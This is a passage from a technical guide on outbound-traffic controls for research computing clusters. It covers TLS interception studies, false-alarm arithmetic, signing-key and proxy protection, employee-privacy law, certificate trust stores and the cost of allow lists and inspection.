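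Some useful checks ignore the content, so they catch files that nobody thought to mark. If a job has only downloaded packages all week and then tries to send 40 MB to github.com, the change is suspicious whatever the 40 MB contains. Size limits are another such check. Metrics usually take a few kilobytes per request, so a 2 GB request to the tracking service is probably a model checkpoint that a researcher's script saved there by default.

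### What a content check can't recognise

A checker can act only on what it can read and recognise, so data that somebody has encrypted or disguised before sending may pass. Decrypting the TLS connection removes only the outer layer of encryption. Research ideas are also hard to detect, because a method that fits in a few sentences has no standard format and a paraphrase of it contains none of the original strings.

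Adding more patterns doesn't remove this limit. An administrator can instead permit only content of an expected form. For example, a rule for metrics could accept named numbers in a fixed structure, up to a set size and rate, and refuse any body that the proxy can't parse. Permitted content can still leak some information, and the size and rate limits determine how much. Credentials would fit under any practical limit, so it's safer to keep them at the proxy.

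Content inspection is much better at catching accidental leaks than at stopping a determined sender, so a week without alarms doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the workloads on a cluster make 10 million outside requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector flags 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That sounds excellent, but on an average day it produces:

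- **True alarms:** 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- **False alarms:** 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, a day's alarms take more than 830 hours, a full day's work for over a hundred people.

In general, if *N* is the number of requests, *h* the number of harmful ones, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

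*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(*N* − *h*))

Raising the detection rate *d* to 100% would add only about one true alarm every ten days. Reducing the false-alarm rate *f* to one in a million would leave about 10 false alarms a day beside the 10 true ones, so about half the alarms would be worth an analyst's time. As a rule of thumb, *f* has to be about as small as the share of requests that are harmful, and that share may be far below the one in a million assumed here. With one harmful request a month, the original detector would produce some 300,000 false alarms for each true one.

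Unlike alerting, blocking stops harmless requests that the proxy flags by mistake. If these errors fall at random at a rate of 0.1 percent, a job that makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice the errors tend to cluster. One library whose file names look like access tokens might cause thousands of false alarms, and correcting a single rule would remove them all. The number of false alarms should fall after the first weeks if someone corrects the rules.

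### Narrow rules on regular traffic

An administrator can cut the false alarms by running the detector on fewer requests. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million requests are uploads to hosts that accept data from users, and all ten harmful requests are among them. Running the same detector on only those uploads still produces 9.9 true alarms but only about 200 false ones.

A more specific rule can reduce the number further. The earlier rule for github.com, which refuses uploads to any account except the laboratory's own, checks the account name instead of estimating whether a file looks confidential. It is wrong only when a researcher has a good reason to upload elsewhere, such as contributing a fix to an open-source project. That might happen twice a day, and each case is easy to settle by asking the researcher.

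Rules like this suit machine traffic because it is regular. A training job downloads its code, packages and model, then sends metrics of similar size at steady intervals until it finishes, so most of the pattern can be written down before the job starts. Office staff browse unpredictably, so a company inspecting their traffic has to rely more on broad content matching, which causes false alarms.

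Rules are harder to write for agents than for training jobs because an agent chooses its own requests, and two runs of the same task can produce quite different traffic. An agent's rules should therefore be based on its task instead of past traffic. For example, an agent fixing a bug in one repository may need to read dozens of websites, but it only needs to upload code to that repository.

### Measurements of intercepted connections

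Security researchers have long worried that interception weakens the connections it inspects, because the proxy's connection to the outside server is only as secure as the proxy's TLS software. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in real traffic, using 7.75 billion TLS handshakes.

The researchers detected interception by checking whether the browser named in a web request's header matched the TLS greeting. Each browser's greeting has a characteristic set of ciphers and options. An intercepting proxy usually passes the header on but sends its own greeting. If the header names Firefox and the greeting offers a cipher that Firefox has never supported, something between the browser and the server has replaced the greeting.

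Durumeric and colleagues applied the method at Mozilla's update servers for Firefox, a group of popular shopping sites, and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. At the update servers, they monitored the traffic from the network and couldn't see the header. But only certain versions of Firefox contact those servers, so they knew what the greeting should look like. They graded each connection from A, equivalent to a modern browser, to F, meaning an attacker on the route could intercept and decrypt it. They compared that grade with the one the browser would have earned on its own.

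| Where | When | Connections intercepted | Of those, less secure | Of those, severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | August–September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The table uses the figures from the paper's detailed results. The paper's introduction gives higher shares for "less secure" (97, 32 and 54 percent) and doesn't explain the difference.

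The Cloudflare interception rate is the least certain. The researchers initially found 31 percent, but automated programs often pretend to be browsers, which looks the same as interception. They narrowed the sample to large US networks that serve ordinary users and still cautioned that abuse might inflate the figure.

Much of this interception had little to do with company gateways. Two unidentified sources on Android phones accounted for nearly half of the intercepted Firefox connections, and antivirus programs were prominent at the other two sites. The traffic most like a research cluster's is the subset of shopping-site connections that showed signs of a network device. Interception made 62.3 percent of those connections less secure and left 58.1 percent severely broken. The researchers also tested twelve corporate products in early 2016. With default settings, eleven weakened connections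 and five introduced severe flaws. The one product that did not weaken connections copied the browser's own list of ciphers.

Interception also improved some connections, including 14 percent of those intercepted at Cloudflare, mostly because the browsers were old. This matters for a cluster, where the programs behind the proxy are more likely to be pip, Git and Python scripts than up-to-date browsers. Research code sometimes has certificate checks switched off, usually to silence an error message. A strict proxy would restore the check on the outside connection. The study can't show how often this would help, because it compared proxies only with browsers.

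### Faults in thirteen appliances

For *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (2018), Waked, Mannan and Youssef tested thirteen appliances between July 2017 and March 2018, from free software to expensive systems for large companies. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2020, extended *To Intercept or Not to Intercept* (2018), in which the same researchers had tested six appliances and found two that didn't validate certificates at all.

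The set-up used three virtual machines: a client, the appliance, and a web server that presented certificates that had expired, named the wrong site, or came from an unknown issuer. Firefox refused all of them on a direct connection, so an appliance that accepted one was less strict than the browser it was meant to protect. The researchers kept the default settings unless a test required a change.

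Every appliance failed in some way. The main faults, with the measures that address them, were:

| Fault | Appliances affected | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate validation by default | 4 of 13 | Switch validation on and test it |
| Same signing key in every installation | 3 | Generate a new key before first use |
| Signing key stored without encryption | 9 | Keep the key in dedicated hardware |
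| Outside certificates accepted if the appliance's own authority had signed them | 4 | Remove that authority from the list used for outside sites |
| Certificates accepted with an obsolete signature method (MD5) | 11 | Refuse old methods |
| No check for revoked certificates | 10 | Enable revocation checks or choose another product |

Administrators could not always rely on an appliance's settings or documentation. Two of the four appliances that skipped validation had a checkbox for accepting all certificates, ticked by default. Unticking it fixed one appliance but had no effect on the other. According to another appliance's manual, installation would generate a signing key, but Waked and colleagues got the same key each time they installed it.

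Updates didn't reliably help either. A newer build of one product accepted expired intermediate certificates that the older build had blocked. After the first round of tests, the researchers contacted six vendors, and three replied. One said it opposed TLS interception on principle but included the feature because customers asked for it.

### Official warnings and the evidence since

*HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a March 2017 alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cited the work of Durumeric and colleagues and warned that a client behind an inspecting product can't independently validate the outside connection. It advised organisations to weigh the benefits of inspection against the risks and to make sure their product checks certificates properly, but it didn't tell them to stop inspecting.

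In November 2019 the National Security Agency (NSA) published its own advisory, *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection*. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) describes it as a short document on the risks and challenges of inspection and ways to mitigate them. The title suggests that the NSA saw inspection as something to manage rather than ban.

All these measurements are at least eight years old, and several of the tested products have since been replaced or heavily revised. TLS 1.3 has also removed many of the weak ciphers that lowered the grades, at least where both the proxy and the server use it. Fisher and Valenta reported in *Monsters in the Middleboxes* that interception was still common, and released a library for detecting it and a public dashboard. Hwang (2025), in *On the Validation of Web X.509 Certificates by TLS Interception Products*, reviews a 2022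 journal study that tested how such products handle a certificate's subject, permitted uses and revocation. No public retest from 2023 to 2026 seems to be as broad as the older studies, so there is little basis for saying how many current products have the old faults.

Vendors' notices show that revocation checks remain a weak point. Versions of one gateway before 12.2.20 check whether a certificate has been revoked over HTTP/1.0, an old version of the web protocol that DigiCert, a large certificate authority, no longer supports. According to Skyhigh Security's *Prevent OCSP and CRL Check Failures After DigiCert Ends HTTP/1.0 Support*, the affected gateways can no longer detect when a DigiCert-signed certificate has been revoked and so don't block it. Upgrading fixes the problem, but it shows that a proxy can pass every test when an organisation installs it and later become less strict without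 any change to its settings.

### Protecting the signing key

Interception introduces a new secret, the private certificate authority's signing key. Anyone who copies it can make a certificate for any website, and every machine that trusts the authority will accept that certificate. A thief with the key and a position on the network could impersonate PyPI and supply altered packages.

Organisations can keep the proxy's signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs certificates on request without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the proxy can't copy the key for later use but can still request signatures, so the module should log and limit them. With selective interception, the training job from the earlier sections needs decryption for only four hosts. If the proxy renews each host's substitute certificate daily, it needs four signatures a day, and any more are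 worth investigating.

The cluster should also have its own certificate authority, which staff laptops don't trust, so that stealing its key gives no access to employees' email or banking sessions. An administrator can restrict the authority further with name constraints, which list the names it may certify, but software doesn't always enforce them. All thirteen appliances that Waked and colleagues tested accepted a certificate that violated its issuer's name constraints, so an administrator should run the same test on the cluster's own programs before relying on the constraints.

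Short-lived certificates limit the damage if somebody steals the private key of a single substitute certificate, because the thief can impersonate only one site, and only until the certificate expires. Revoking the certificate early may not work, because the workload may have no way to learn that it was revoked. vifi (2025), in *FortiProxy and Explicit Web Proxy resigned certificate do not support CRL*, a support note from the vendor Fortinet, explains that Fortinet's substitute certificates don't include the address of a revocation list. Revocation matters much less if certificates last only one day.

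Giving substitute certificates a short lifetime doesn't help if the signing key is stolen, since the thief can sign new ones. For that case, the organisation can keep its root authority offline and use it to approve a working authority that lasts perhaps a month. It should also practise removing a compromised authority from every trust store, including the ones inside container images.

### Protecting the proxy

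The proxy handles readable code, prompts and metrics from every job whose traffic it decrypts, and perhaps the credentials it adds on their behalf. An intruder could gain more by compromising it than by compromising any single compute node. The proxy also has to process whatever outside servers send back. Durumeric and colleagues pointed to one antivirus product with ten publicly disclosed flaws in eight months, including one that let an attacker use a specially made certificate to run code on the user's machine.

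The proxy should therefore run on its own machine, receive prompt updates, and have no accounts for researchers. Its own outbound connections should be denied by default, or a compromised proxy could send data anywhere. Running the code that parses requests as a separate process, without access to stored credentials, limits what one flaw can expose. Administrators can also restrict who reads the inspection logs. Check Point's *HTTPS Inspection*, a manual for a commercial gateway, describes a specific permission that administrators need to see every field in these logs. How long to keep the logs depends partly on privacy.

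Selective interception reduces the exposure as well, because the proxy can't reveal the contents of connections it never decrypted.

### Testing the outside connection

The proxy should check the name, dates and signatures on an outside server's certificate, and refuse revoked certificates and obsolete versions of TLS. Passing a bad certificate through with a warning isn't enough on a cluster, because usually nobody is there to read the warning.

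An administrator can check this with badssl.com, a public site with deliberately faulty certificates. CISA recommends confirming that a client that refuses one of these certificates on a direct connection also refuses it through the proxy. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a similar comparison between browsers and an inspecting product. Its example of a dangerous difference is a revoked certificate that Chrome rejects but the product accepts.

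*Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025), which describes a set of security tests that run inside a browser, notes that a proxy may replace a faulty certificate with one the browser trusts. The browser then appears to have accepted a bad certificate that it never saw. On a cluster, this result means the proxy failed to reject the faulty certificate, and changing the client won't fix it.

A cluster's allow list would normally block badssl.com. The organisation can add a temporary rule for one test job, or run its own server with faulty certificates on a test network outside the proxy. Running its own server takes more work to set up, but lets the organisation run the tests automatically every night and after each update. The test job should use the same tools as the researchers, such as pip and Git. Each round should also include a valid certificate, because a proxy that has stopped working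 would reject all the faulty ones too.

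## Privacy of researchers and of the data they handle

The log entries for job-8141, the training job in the earlier examples, contain no name, but the scheduler's records link the job to the researcher who submitted it, so the log is also a record of that person's work. How much the log reveals depends mainly on whether the control counts bytes, checks host names or reads contents.

### What each record reveals

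A volume total reveals the least, and a daily figure for the whole cluster reveals almost nothing about any one person. A minute-by-minute count for each user is more intrusive because it shows when people start and stop work and how they compare with their colleagues. In 2007 a Romanian company used a similar record to confront Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, with charts indicating that he was more active on the internet than his colleagues. His case later reached the European Court of Human Rights. An egress cap rarely needs such detail, since even a personal monthly quota requires only one running total per person.

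An allow list creates a record of what researchers are interested in, even if the organisation does not intend to monitor anyone, because the proxy logs each host name it checks. Most permitted entries reveal little, since every host on the list has a research purpose, but a team's sudden downloads from a protein database may reveal an unannounced project. Refused entries can be much more personal. If a researcher using a remote desktop on the cluster opens a link to a fertility clinic or a rival laboratory's careers page, the proxy refuses the connection and logs the host name, the time and the account.

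Decrypted traffic can include passwords, private messages and unpublished drafts. It can also expose people who have never used the cluster. For example, a researcher who sends interview transcripts to a hosted model for summarising includes the participants' words, and perhaps their names and illnesses, in the request body. The participants agreed to let a research team see that material, but probably nobody told them that a security analyst might see it too.

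| Record | From an unattended training job | From a person's own browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Volume totals | How much the job sent | Working hours and breaks |
| Hosts visited | Tools and data sources | Health, finances, plans to change jobs |
| Decrypted contents | Code, metrics, access tokens, research data | Passwords, messages, drafts |

### Decrypting workloads and leaving people's browsing alone

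People read their messages and look up their symptoms on laptops and, less often, on login nodes, but training jobs don't generate this kind of personal traffic. An organisation that decrypts only the traffic of unattended workloads therefore avoids most of the intrusion while still inspecting the machines that can read the most valuable files.

Configuring laptops and login nodes not to trust the cluster's certificate authority, already a precaution against key theft, also enforces this separation. If a configuration mistake sent a laptop's traffic through the intercepting proxy, the connection would fail before the proxy could read anything, so researchers don't have to rely on a promise that nobody will look.

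If laptops and login nodes are exempt from TLS interception, nobody checks the contents of what they upload. The organisation can compensate by limiting what those machines can read. A login node that can't read the model weights can't upload them, and it can still have an allow list and a volume cap.

Workload traffic still contains some personal material. Researchers often put their own access tokens in a job's settings, and a personal GitHub token may give access to private projects unrelated to the laboratory. The proxy can read the token every time the job uses it. Issuing a separate credential for each project and storing it at the proxy removes the need for personal tokens.

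Notebooks, in which researchers type code, run it and see the result, are harder to classify. They often run on compute nodes, so their network addresses identify them as workloads, but a researcher may also use one to open a private document or fetch personal mail. The scheduler normally records which sessions are interactive, so the organisation can treat their traffic as people's traffic and leave it encrypted. It then can't check the content of traffic from sessions that may have access to valuable data. Where that risk is too great, the organisation can decrypt the traffic, tell the researcher so at the start of the session, and use a very short allow list that excludes mail and document services.

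An agent that works through a researcher's mailbox or chat history raises the same problem even though nobody is typing. Shared documents may also contain comments from collaborators at other institutions who never saw the laboratory's policy. The organisation should therefore classify a workload by the data it handles as well as by whether a person is present.

### A survey of attitudes to interception

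Ruoti, O'Neil and colleagues (2015), in *At Least Tell Me*, asked members of the public what they thought of TLS proxies, the devices that carry out interception. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each person a dollar. After discarding spam and confused answers, they had 1,049 responses from February 2014 and 927 from a second survey in February 2015. Most participants lived in the United States (87 percent in the first survey and 94 percent in the second), and most of the rest lived in India.

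Both surveys began with a short description of how a proxy decrypts traffic and a list of protective and malicious uses. In the first survey, 49.8 percent of participants called TLS proxies an invasion of privacy, 71.7 percent thought the proxies had acceptable uses, and more than a quarter held both views.

The researchers asked participants an open question about how a proxy on a network they used would affect their opinion of the organisation running the network. They sorted the answers into three groups: 60.8 percent would think worse of the owner, 5.0 percent would think better, and 34.2 percent said it would depend on who the owner was and what the proxy was for. About one in six said they would stop using the network. One participant said they would wonder what the organisation had been collecting and, if it was their employer, would consider working somewhere else.

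Respondents wanted notice even more strongly. In the first survey, 90.7 percent wanted their browser to notify them of a proxy, 74.5 percent wanted a law requiring notice, and 66.8 percent wanted a law requiring consent.

In the second survey, just under half of respondents would accept a proxy without notice or consent on a computer provided by their employer, but 32 percent objected to any proxy when using their own device at work. Ruoti and colleagues found that people tended to ask for consent where they felt in control, as with their own device, and for notice where an organisation was in control, as at a university. This supports exempting researchers' own laptops from interception.

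The 60.8 percent figure may partly reflect a reaction to secrecy, because the description told participants that interception happens silently. A laboratory that announces its proxy might get a milder reaction. The surveys also covered people's own internet use at work, at school, in a café or at home, not the traffic of unattended jobs. With 1,049 answers, random error is about three percentage points either way, but the sample wasn't random. It leaned towards young men, did not target AI researchers, and dates from a period of heavy news coverage of leaked documents about government surveillance. The wish for notice was so widespread that it is probably the safest finding to apply to research clusters.

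### Bărbulescu and Guyvan

In addition to the charts, Bărbulescu's employer had a real-time record of his messages from 5 to 13 July 2007, sent on a Yahoo Messenger account it had asked him to create to answer customers. When he denied any personal use, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée and brother. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

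Ten years later, in *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that those courts had not properly protected his right to respect for private life and correspondence. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring of communications. According to the court's factsheet, *Surveillance at workplace*, the national courts had not established whether he was told beforehand that the company might monitor his communications, and had ignored that nobody told him how far the monitoring went.

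The judgment gives national courts six factors to weigh:

- **Notice:** whether the employee knew about the monitoring, normally in advance and with a clear account of its nature.
- **Extent:** whether it covered the flow of communications or their content, all of them or only some, for how long, and how many people saw the results.
- **Reasons:** what justified it, with weightier reasons necessary for reading content.
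- **Alternatives:** whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the aim.
- **Consequences:** what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the stated purpose.
- **Safeguards:** in particular, whether they prevented the employer from reading content without advance notice.

A laboratory that decrypts traffic to four hosts for unattended jobs can much more easily justify the extent of its monitoring, and its choice not to use less intrusive alternatives, than one that decrypts all traffic for all users. It would still have to explain why an internal mirror or a stricter allow list would not have been enough.

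Communication records that omit the contents also have legal protection. In *Case of Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), a company asked a phone operator for thirteen months of roaming records from an employee's work phone to find out whether he had been abroad when he was supposedly at work. The records listed the date, country, duration and other party's number for each call, but not what was said. The Ukrainian courts decided that the records were not personal data. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed, in a judgment that became final in February 2026. It noted that the company was entitled to such records to split the phone bill, but had used them for an unrelated purpose and had also collected numbers it did not need. The court left open whether the company could have justified this, because the national courts had not examined the question.

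An organisation would have the same problem with a proxy log if it collected host names to stop data leaks and later used them to check attendance.

### Duties under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires an organisation to collect only what it needs and to tell people what it collects. It also requires a written impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The *Guide sécurité des données personnelles* (2023), from the French data protection authority CNIL, quotes the minimum contents: a description of the processing and its purposes, a judgement of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the measures that address them.

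CNIL applied these duties to web proxies in its non-binding *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026). It expects an impact assessment if the processing meets at least two of four criteria: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Employees can count as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them, so a proxy that inspects staff traffic all day would probably meet the last two criteria, which is enough to call for an assessment.

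An organisation can base the processing on its legitimate interests without obtaining consent, but it must weigh those interests against the employees'. It can't rely on the GDPR's security rules as its legal basis, because CNIL considers that they don't by themselves create a legal obligation to install a filtering proxy.

CNIL advises organisations not to decrypt traffic to sites that pose no specific risk, such as those of banks, health services and public administrations. Organisations should not keep what they decrypt unless they find malicious content. They may log the user, the time, the decision and all or part of the web address, though CNIL warns that a full address can contain personal data.

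CNIL's recommendation does not cover outbound traffic analysis or data loss prevention tools, the main reasons a research cluster would intercept TLS. The GDPR still applies to those uses, but a laboratory can follow CNIL's advice only by analogy. A sensible adaptation would be to keep decrypted contents only when a request breaks a rule on uploads.

The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position that would lighten the duty to inform people in low-risk situations and create one EU-wide list of high-risk processing, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin only after Parliament had settled its own position. The European Commission's original proposal, which Mondaq's *EU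 Omnibus* compares with the current text, would relax the duty to inform only for "low-intensity" processing, among other conditions, and routine decryption of employees' traffic would be hard to describe that way.

The proposal also clarifies when records that use a code instead of a name count as personal data. The same record may be personal data for an organisation that can link it to somebody but not for an independent recipient that can't. This would not help a laboratory with its own logs, since its scheduler can link every job number to a researcher. Lewis Silkin notes that companies that process data for another organisation are treated like that organisation, so the change would not help with a monitoring company that handles the laboratory's logs either.

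### Rules in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States

In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this right to systems that are merely capable of such monitoring. A proxy log tied to user accounts is likely to be covered even without decryption, so a German laboratory with a works council should reach an agreement with it before switching the log on. The agreement can settle who may read the log and whether managers can use it in disciplinary cases.

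In guidance published in October 2023, the UK Information Commissioner's Office tells employers who monitor workers to choose the least intrusive means that achieves their purpose, explain the monitoring in terms workers can understand, and carry out an impact assessment where the risk is high. Parliament amended UK data protection law in 2025, so employers should look for a later edition before relying on the 2023 text.

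Consent matters more under American law. The federal Wiretap Act generally prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications unless one party has consented. Employers commonly obtain consent through a signed policy or a notice at login. Some states, including California, require every party's consent in many situations, and a researcher can't consent for an outside collaborator. If the laboratory decrypts only the traffic of unattended workloads, fewer conversations with outside collaborators reach the proxy, but it still needs legal advice for each state where it operates.

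### Safeguards and what they cost in security

Exempting banking and medical sites from decryption is reasonable on staff laptops, although nobody then checks uploads to those sites. The cluster's allow list can omit them, so no exemption is necessary there. If a study exchanges patient data with a hospital, however, the organisation can exempt the hospital's server for that one job and run the job without access to model weights or unrelated projects.

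If the proxy logs decisions but not contents, an analyst can see that a request was refused but can't later reconstruct what somebody tried to send. Much of this loss is avoidable. Web addresses often carry personal details after a question mark, so the proxy can drop that part before logging the address. In the earlier GitHub example, this would remove the words that identified the request as an upload, but the log would still show that the "code-write" rule had refused it. The proxy can also store a hash of each refused file so that staff can later check whether it was an exact copy of a known document. To check for edited copies, which hashes can't identify, the organisation can keep the contents of refused requests in encrypted storage for a few days.

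Short retention limits how much history a curious manager or a thief can read, but it also erases the early stages of a slow theft. CNIL recommends keeping proxy logs for six months to a year and expects a documented reason for anything longer. In the earlier example, the thief needed 600 days to copy a model's weights, so a one-year log would show only the last 365. The organisation can keep its least revealing records longest. For example, it could delete decrypted contents after days and host logs after six months, but keep each project's daily volume totals, without user names, for several years. Those totals would show a long rise in outbound data.

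Under two-person access, an analyst can open stored contents only if a second person approves, preferably someone outside the analyst's management line. The storage system should enforce this by refusing to decrypt anything without both approvals, since a written rule does little to stop an administrator who has the key. Waiting for approval delays investigations, which matters most at night or during an attack, but automatic blocking can continue in the meantime. In an emergency, the organisation can let one person open a record if the system immediately notifies a reviewer, though this weakens the protection and should be rare. CNIL recommends confidentiality agreements for administrators, restricted access to logs and more than one form of authentication, but it doesn't ask for two-person access.

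Telling researchers in writing that their traffic is checked weakens security only slightly. The notice can omit the marker strings and alarm thresholds, and a dishonest insider would discover the proxy at the first refused connection anyway. CNIL's *Les outils informatiques au travail* lists what each employee should learn about workplace monitoring, including its purpose and legal basis, who receives the data, how long the employer keeps it, and how to object or complain. For a filtering proxy, employees should also learn which categories of site are exempt from decryption and that the organisation doesn't keep contents unless it detects something malicious. CNIL recommends informing each person individually, by work email or a signed policy, no later than when they arrive. A cluster can display the main points again whenever somebody opens a notebook whose traffic the proxy decrypts.

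## What the controls cost to run

Most researchers will notice these controls only when a job fails. An allow list delays them while somebody identifies the missing host and approves it. TLS interception takes up administrators' time because programs look for trusted certificates in different places. It also takes much more processing power than relaying traffic.

### Keeping an allow list up to date

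A tool's documentation seldom names every host the tool contacts, so researchers often discover them one failure at a time. A job that needs four unlisted hosts in sequence can take four allow-list requests. If each request takes a day, the researcher waits four days for one installation. Running the job once in audit mode, on a machine that holds nothing sensitive, shows all four hosts together.

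The hosts a service uses can also change without notice. In 2025 Hugging Face was moving its large files to a new storage system, Xet, which uses hosts such as cas-server.xethub.hf.co. An older list of exact names would not include these hosts, so downloads could start to fail even though nobody had changed anything on the cluster. A nightly job that downloads one file from each important service can alert administrators before researchers run into the problem.

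Allow lists tend to become broader over time because users complain within minutes about a missing entry, but an entry that is too broad inconveniences nobody. After the fifth request for another subdomain, a busy reviewer may approve a wildcard to stop the requests, which can be as broad as the CloudFront entry on Cloudera's list. Expiry dates help only if someone enforces them. A monthly count of wildcards, and of entries that no job has used for 90 days, would show whether anyone does.

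### An estimate of researcher time lost

The working time that approvals cost each month is roughly

*L* = *R* × (*h* + *bW*)

where *R* is the number of requests, *h* is the time a researcher spends diagnosing the failure and writing the request, *W* is the wait in working hours, and *b* is the share of the researcher's work that stops during the wait.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take 100 researchers who each make one request a month and spend half an hour on it.

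| Wait | Share of work blocked | Researcher hours lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 75 |
| 8 hours | 25% | 250 |
| 8 hours | 75% | 650 |
| 24 hours | 25% | 650 |

At 160 working hours a month, 650 hours is the time of about four full-time researchers. Reviewing 100 requests at 15 minutes each takes only 25 hours, so most of the loss comes from requests waiting in a queue. Putting one reviewer on duty each day would cut the wait from eight hours to one, saving 175 hours in this example.

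The formula leaves out idle hardware. If a job on 512 graphics processors stops at a refused download at 6 p.m. and the reviewer returns at 9 a.m., the job wastes 7,680 processor-hours unless the scheduler gives the nodes to someone else. A short test avoids most of this waste by contacting every host the job needs from an ordinary node before the scheduler reserves any graphics processors.

 ### Where programs look for certificates

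After an administrator adds the private certificate authority to a Linux node's system trust store, Git can download code through the intercepting proxy, but a Python script on the same node may stop with a certificate error. As documented, Git on Linux normally uses the system's store, while Requests, a popular Python library for web requests, uses a list of authorities from a separate package, certifi.

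The table summarises the official documentation for common research tools.

| Program | Where it normally looks | How to add the private authority |
|---|---|---|
| Git | System store, on most Linux installations | System store, or the `http.sslCAInfo` setting |
| pip 24.2 or later, with Python 3.10 or later | System store and certifi | System store |
| Python programs that use Requests | certifi | `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` variable |
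| Conda | certifi | `ssl_verify` setting: a certificate file, or `truststore` for the system store |
| Java | A file called `cacerts` in the Java installation | The `keytool` program |
| Any program in a container | Files inside the container image | Add it when building the image |

Programs written in the same language can behave differently on two similar machines. Some Linux distributions link Java's trust store file to the system trust store, so their own Java packages work at once, while a copy of Java downloaded from elsewhere fails. Python 3.13's standard TLS module has stricter default checks, so it can reject a badly formatted private authority certificate that Python 3.12 accepts. Reissuing the certificate in the correct format fixes that. Programs that use certificate pinning need separate treatment, whatever the trust store contains.

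Under selective interception, the file named in `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` must contain the public authorities as well as the private one, because it replaces the certifi list instead of extending it. If it contains only the private authority, a script can reach github.com, which the proxy decrypts, but not pypi.org, which the proxy relays with the site's genuine public certificate.

### Switching certificate checks off

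All of these tools except Java have a simple setting that skips the certificate check, and a researcher who searches for the error message will soon find that setting. Once the job works, the researcher has little reason to turn the check back on.

With the check off, the program accepts a certificate from anyone. For hosts that the proxy decrypts, the proxy still checks the outside server, but another machine on the internal network could impersonate the proxy. For relayed hosts, nothing checks the server, so a job that installs packages from a relayed pypi.org could install code from an impostor. The setting also stays in the script when it is copied elsewhere, including to a collaborator's cluster that has no proxy.

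Prepared images remove the reason for the shortcut. An administrator builds base images with the private certificate authority already in the system store, the Java trust store and a combined certificate file, and sets the environment variables that tools need. Before releasing an image, the administrator runs an automated test that has each tool connect to one host whose traffic is decrypted and one whose traffic is relayed, and checks that the tool rejects a faulty certificate. For researchers' own images, the job launcher can attach the same certificate file and set the same variables.

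Images should contain the organisation's root certificate, not the certificate of the intermediate authority that signs the proxy's substitute certificates. Staff can then replace the intermediate authority every month without rebuilding the images, as long as the proxy sends the intermediate certificate with each substitute. Staff can also scan job scripts and images for any remaining settings that turn off certificate checks, such as Git's `http.sslVerify=false`. Each one probably marks a tool that the base image doesn't yet support.

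### Effects on throughput

Each intercepted connection requires two TLS handshakes. These involve slow public-key calculations and take as much computation for a small file as for a large one.

NSS Labs' *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Test Report* (2025) compares the throughput of seven commercial firewalls on encrypted and unencrypted web traffic, with inspection on for both. Depending on the product, encrypted throughput was 4 to 21 percent of unencrypted throughput for the smallest responses and 10 to 48 percent for responses of about 114 KB. Each test connection carried a single request, which is more demanding than much real traffic because programs often send many requests over one connection. *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* (2025), an NSS Labs blog post on the same test, gives efficiencies of roughly 70 to 90 percent, which don't match the full report's measurements.

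CyberRatings, a non-profit testing body, reports in *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Test Results Show That Encryption and Evasions Matter* (2023) that average connection rates on eight products were 65 to 86.5 percent lower for encrypted traffic. One of them, a Forcepoint device, handled about 10,000 Mbit/s of unencrypted web traffic and about 1,200 Mbit/s with TLS 1.3 (CyberRatings, 2023). The vendor SonicWall reports a smaller drop, from 6.5 to 3.6 Gbit/s, in a test of its own product. An organisation should therefore size its equipment by encrypted throughput, as CyberRatings' *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Report* (2023) recommends.

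In 2013, NSS Labs measured an average performance loss of about 74 percent on seven firewalls. NSS Labs (2018) tested ten and found that average throughput fell by 60 percent and the connection rate by 92 percent, but cautioned that the results with and without TLS were not directly comparable. These older results are now mainly of historical interest because hardware and TLS have changed, though the 2025 results still show a performance loss.

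A research cluster's busiest moment may be when many jobs start together. If 1,000 jobs each open 150 connections to install packages, the device has to set up 150,000 connections. In the 2025 test with responses of about 26 KB, the slowest product handled 847 encrypted connections a second and the fastest 19,524. At those rates, setting up all 150,000 would take between about eight seconds and three minutes. Starting jobs a few seconds apart, or installing packages once in a shared image, would lower the peak.

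Large downloads depend more on total throughput. NSS Labs also gives each product an overall rating, based on 95 percent encrypted traffic, ranging from 642 to 7,626 Mbit/s. At 642 Mbit/s, the 15 GB model in the earlier training job would take just over three minutes. Selective interception can save more time than a faster device, because the proxy then decrypts only about 23 MB of that job's traffic, which takes less than a third of a second at the same rate.

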